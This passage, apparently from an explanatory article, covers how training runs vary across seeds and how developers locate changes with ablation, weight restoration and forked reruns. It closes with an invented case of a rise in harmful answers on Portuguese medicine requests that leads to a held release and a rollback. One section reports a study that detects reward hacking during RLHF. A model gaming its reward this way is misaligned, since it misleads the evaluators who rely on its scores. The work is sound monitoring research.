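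The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer. That measure is continuous, but a single bad digit still dominates it, so their results on MMLU are more convincing. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways, and trained each copy further on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. With 5% MMLU, nearly every copy failed. With 10%, some copies stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or more, and the ordinary loss on the questions also split into groups. With more than 20%, all copies scored around 25% or better. The loss on the training data, however, formed one smooth cluster.

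These experiments varied the model's size and data rather than the training step, but they still affect how a developer should interpret a comparison run. If only 30% of runs acquire an ability, there is a 17% chance that none of five new runs will show it, even though the first run did acquire it.

The Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, were much more alike. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Both runs had spikes in the loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Their weight statistics, analysed with a hidden Markov model, had departed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy suffered. Without other runs for comparison, nobody would have known that these two were abnormal. But the statistics predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which leaves little time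 to act. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier, so stability in small models is weak evidence that a larger one will be stable.

A change can recur across seeds and still be gradual. In the smallest Pythia models, the Markov model placed its boundaries at about training steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with little variation between seeds. These boundaries are almost evenly spaced, so the Markov model may again have split a slow drift into stages, as it would in every run.

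Average scores can also make runs look more alike than they are. On two science benchmarks, models that differed only in their random seed scored about 0.5 for agreement on individual answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer comparing seeds should therefore look at results on the affected slice, and preferably at individual answers.

### Remove, restore, rerun

If the change recurs, causal tests can help to locate it and find out what produced it.

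| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspected component | The new behaviour disappears | The current model needs the component |
| Remove the suspected component | Nothing happens | The model doesn't need it, or other components do the same job |
| Restore the component's earlier weights | The old behaviour returns | Much of the change is in this component |
| Restore the component's earlier weights | The model breaks down | The old component no longer fits the rest |
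| Rerun with one factor altered | The change disappears in every rerun | The factor was necessary in this setting |
| Rerun with one factor altered | The change comes later | The factor affects the timing |
| Rerun with one factor altered | Nothing is different | The factor probably isn't the cause |

Removing components is the quickest test, but like the ablations of quiet features, it shows only what the model depends on at that checkpoint, not how the ability arose. The test also requires removing randomly chosen components for comparison.

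Restoring a component needs a similar control, because representations move during training and an old head may receive inputs it can't use. If restoring two unrelated heads damages the model just as much, the test provides no evidence about the suspected heads. The developer can also put the new component into the old model. If the new behaviour appears there, that component is enough to produce it.

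Reruns require the most computation. Barez and colleagues call them forked runs, because several continuations start from the same checkpoint. The developer first needs forks that differ only in random noise, such as the order of the data, to see how much the outcome varies by chance. The survey cites work by Frankle and colleagues in which forks from early in training could end in quite different solutions, while later forks tended to end in closely related ones. An early change therefore needs more forks than a late one. Frankle and colleagues compared two forks by moving in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and measuring the loss. If the loss rises sharply on the way, the models probably work differently, but they may also use different mechanisms when it stays low.

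Changing only one factor is hard. Barez and colleagues cite research by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make the model memorise more of what remained. A fork trained without the suspect data may therefore behave differently because of a side effect the test wasn't designed to measure.

### Checks that developers described in 2026

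OpenAI's comparison of goblin mentions during training and Anthropic's removal of lines from Claude Code's system prompt were checks of this kind. But both companies were explaining behaviour that users had already seen, and neither account describes tests of the model's internals.

Academic work has gone further with intermediate checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that classifies the changes between successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A change counts as reward hacking if the reward rises while people judge the answers to be worse, and as collapse if the reward and the judged quality both fall. A model fitted to signs such as falling output diversity predicted later reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. The model can help evaluators choose which checkpoints to examine, but it makes too many errors to be the only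 basis for a release decision.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer is training a chatbot with reinforcement learning and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. A frozen probe for refusal runs on 100 equal slices of test requests. Before training, the developer set these rules:

- If an alarm survives the cheap checks, rerun the full safety tests on the affected slice.
- If more than 5% of answers in any slice are harmful, hold the release.
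- Return to an earlier checkpoint only if reruns from it avoid the change.

At step 2,400, the probe's readings drop sharply on requests about medicines in Portuguese. The overall rate of harmful answers has risen only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The developer measures the step-2,000 checkpoint again and gets the same reading as before, so the test software is probably fine. A refitted probe works as well as the old one did, which could mean that the representation moved without affecting behaviour. The log shows a constant learning rate, but a set of translated customer dialogues entered the training data at step 2,200.

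The developer writes 400 new requests for the slice. The old checkpoint gives 8 harmful answers and the new one gives 44, a rise from 2% to 11% and a difference of about five standard errors. The average probability of refusing also falls, from 0.96 to 0.87, so the result doesn't depend on the grader's threshold for harm. The developer reruns the full safety tests on the slice and holds the release that afternoon, without waiting for causal tests, because users would receive the harmful answers whatever the mechanism. The developer also pauses training, because any further steps would be lost if the run had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

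Restoring the step-2,000 weights of two suspected heads lowers the harmful rate to 4%, while restoring two other heads leaves it at 11%. Training four forks from step 2,200 takes three more days. The two with the translated dialogues reach 10% and 12%, and the two without them stay at 2% and 3%. With only four forks, this exact pattern would still occur one time in sixteen if each fork had a 50% chance of changing. But the date in the log points to the same cause, and going back loses only 200 steps of training.

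The developer returns to step 2,200, removes the dialogues and resumes training. Before release, it reruns the safety tests on every slice, because removing the dialogues may have changed something else.

If the new requests had shown 2% at both checkpoints, the developer would have kept the release on schedule and tested the slice again at the next few checkpoints. If the forks without the dialogues had also reached 11%, going back would only have repeated the problem, so the developer would have kept the release on hold and looked for another cause. If the model had already been in use, the developer would have restored the previous version as soon as the new requests confirmed the rise, and run the forks afterwards.
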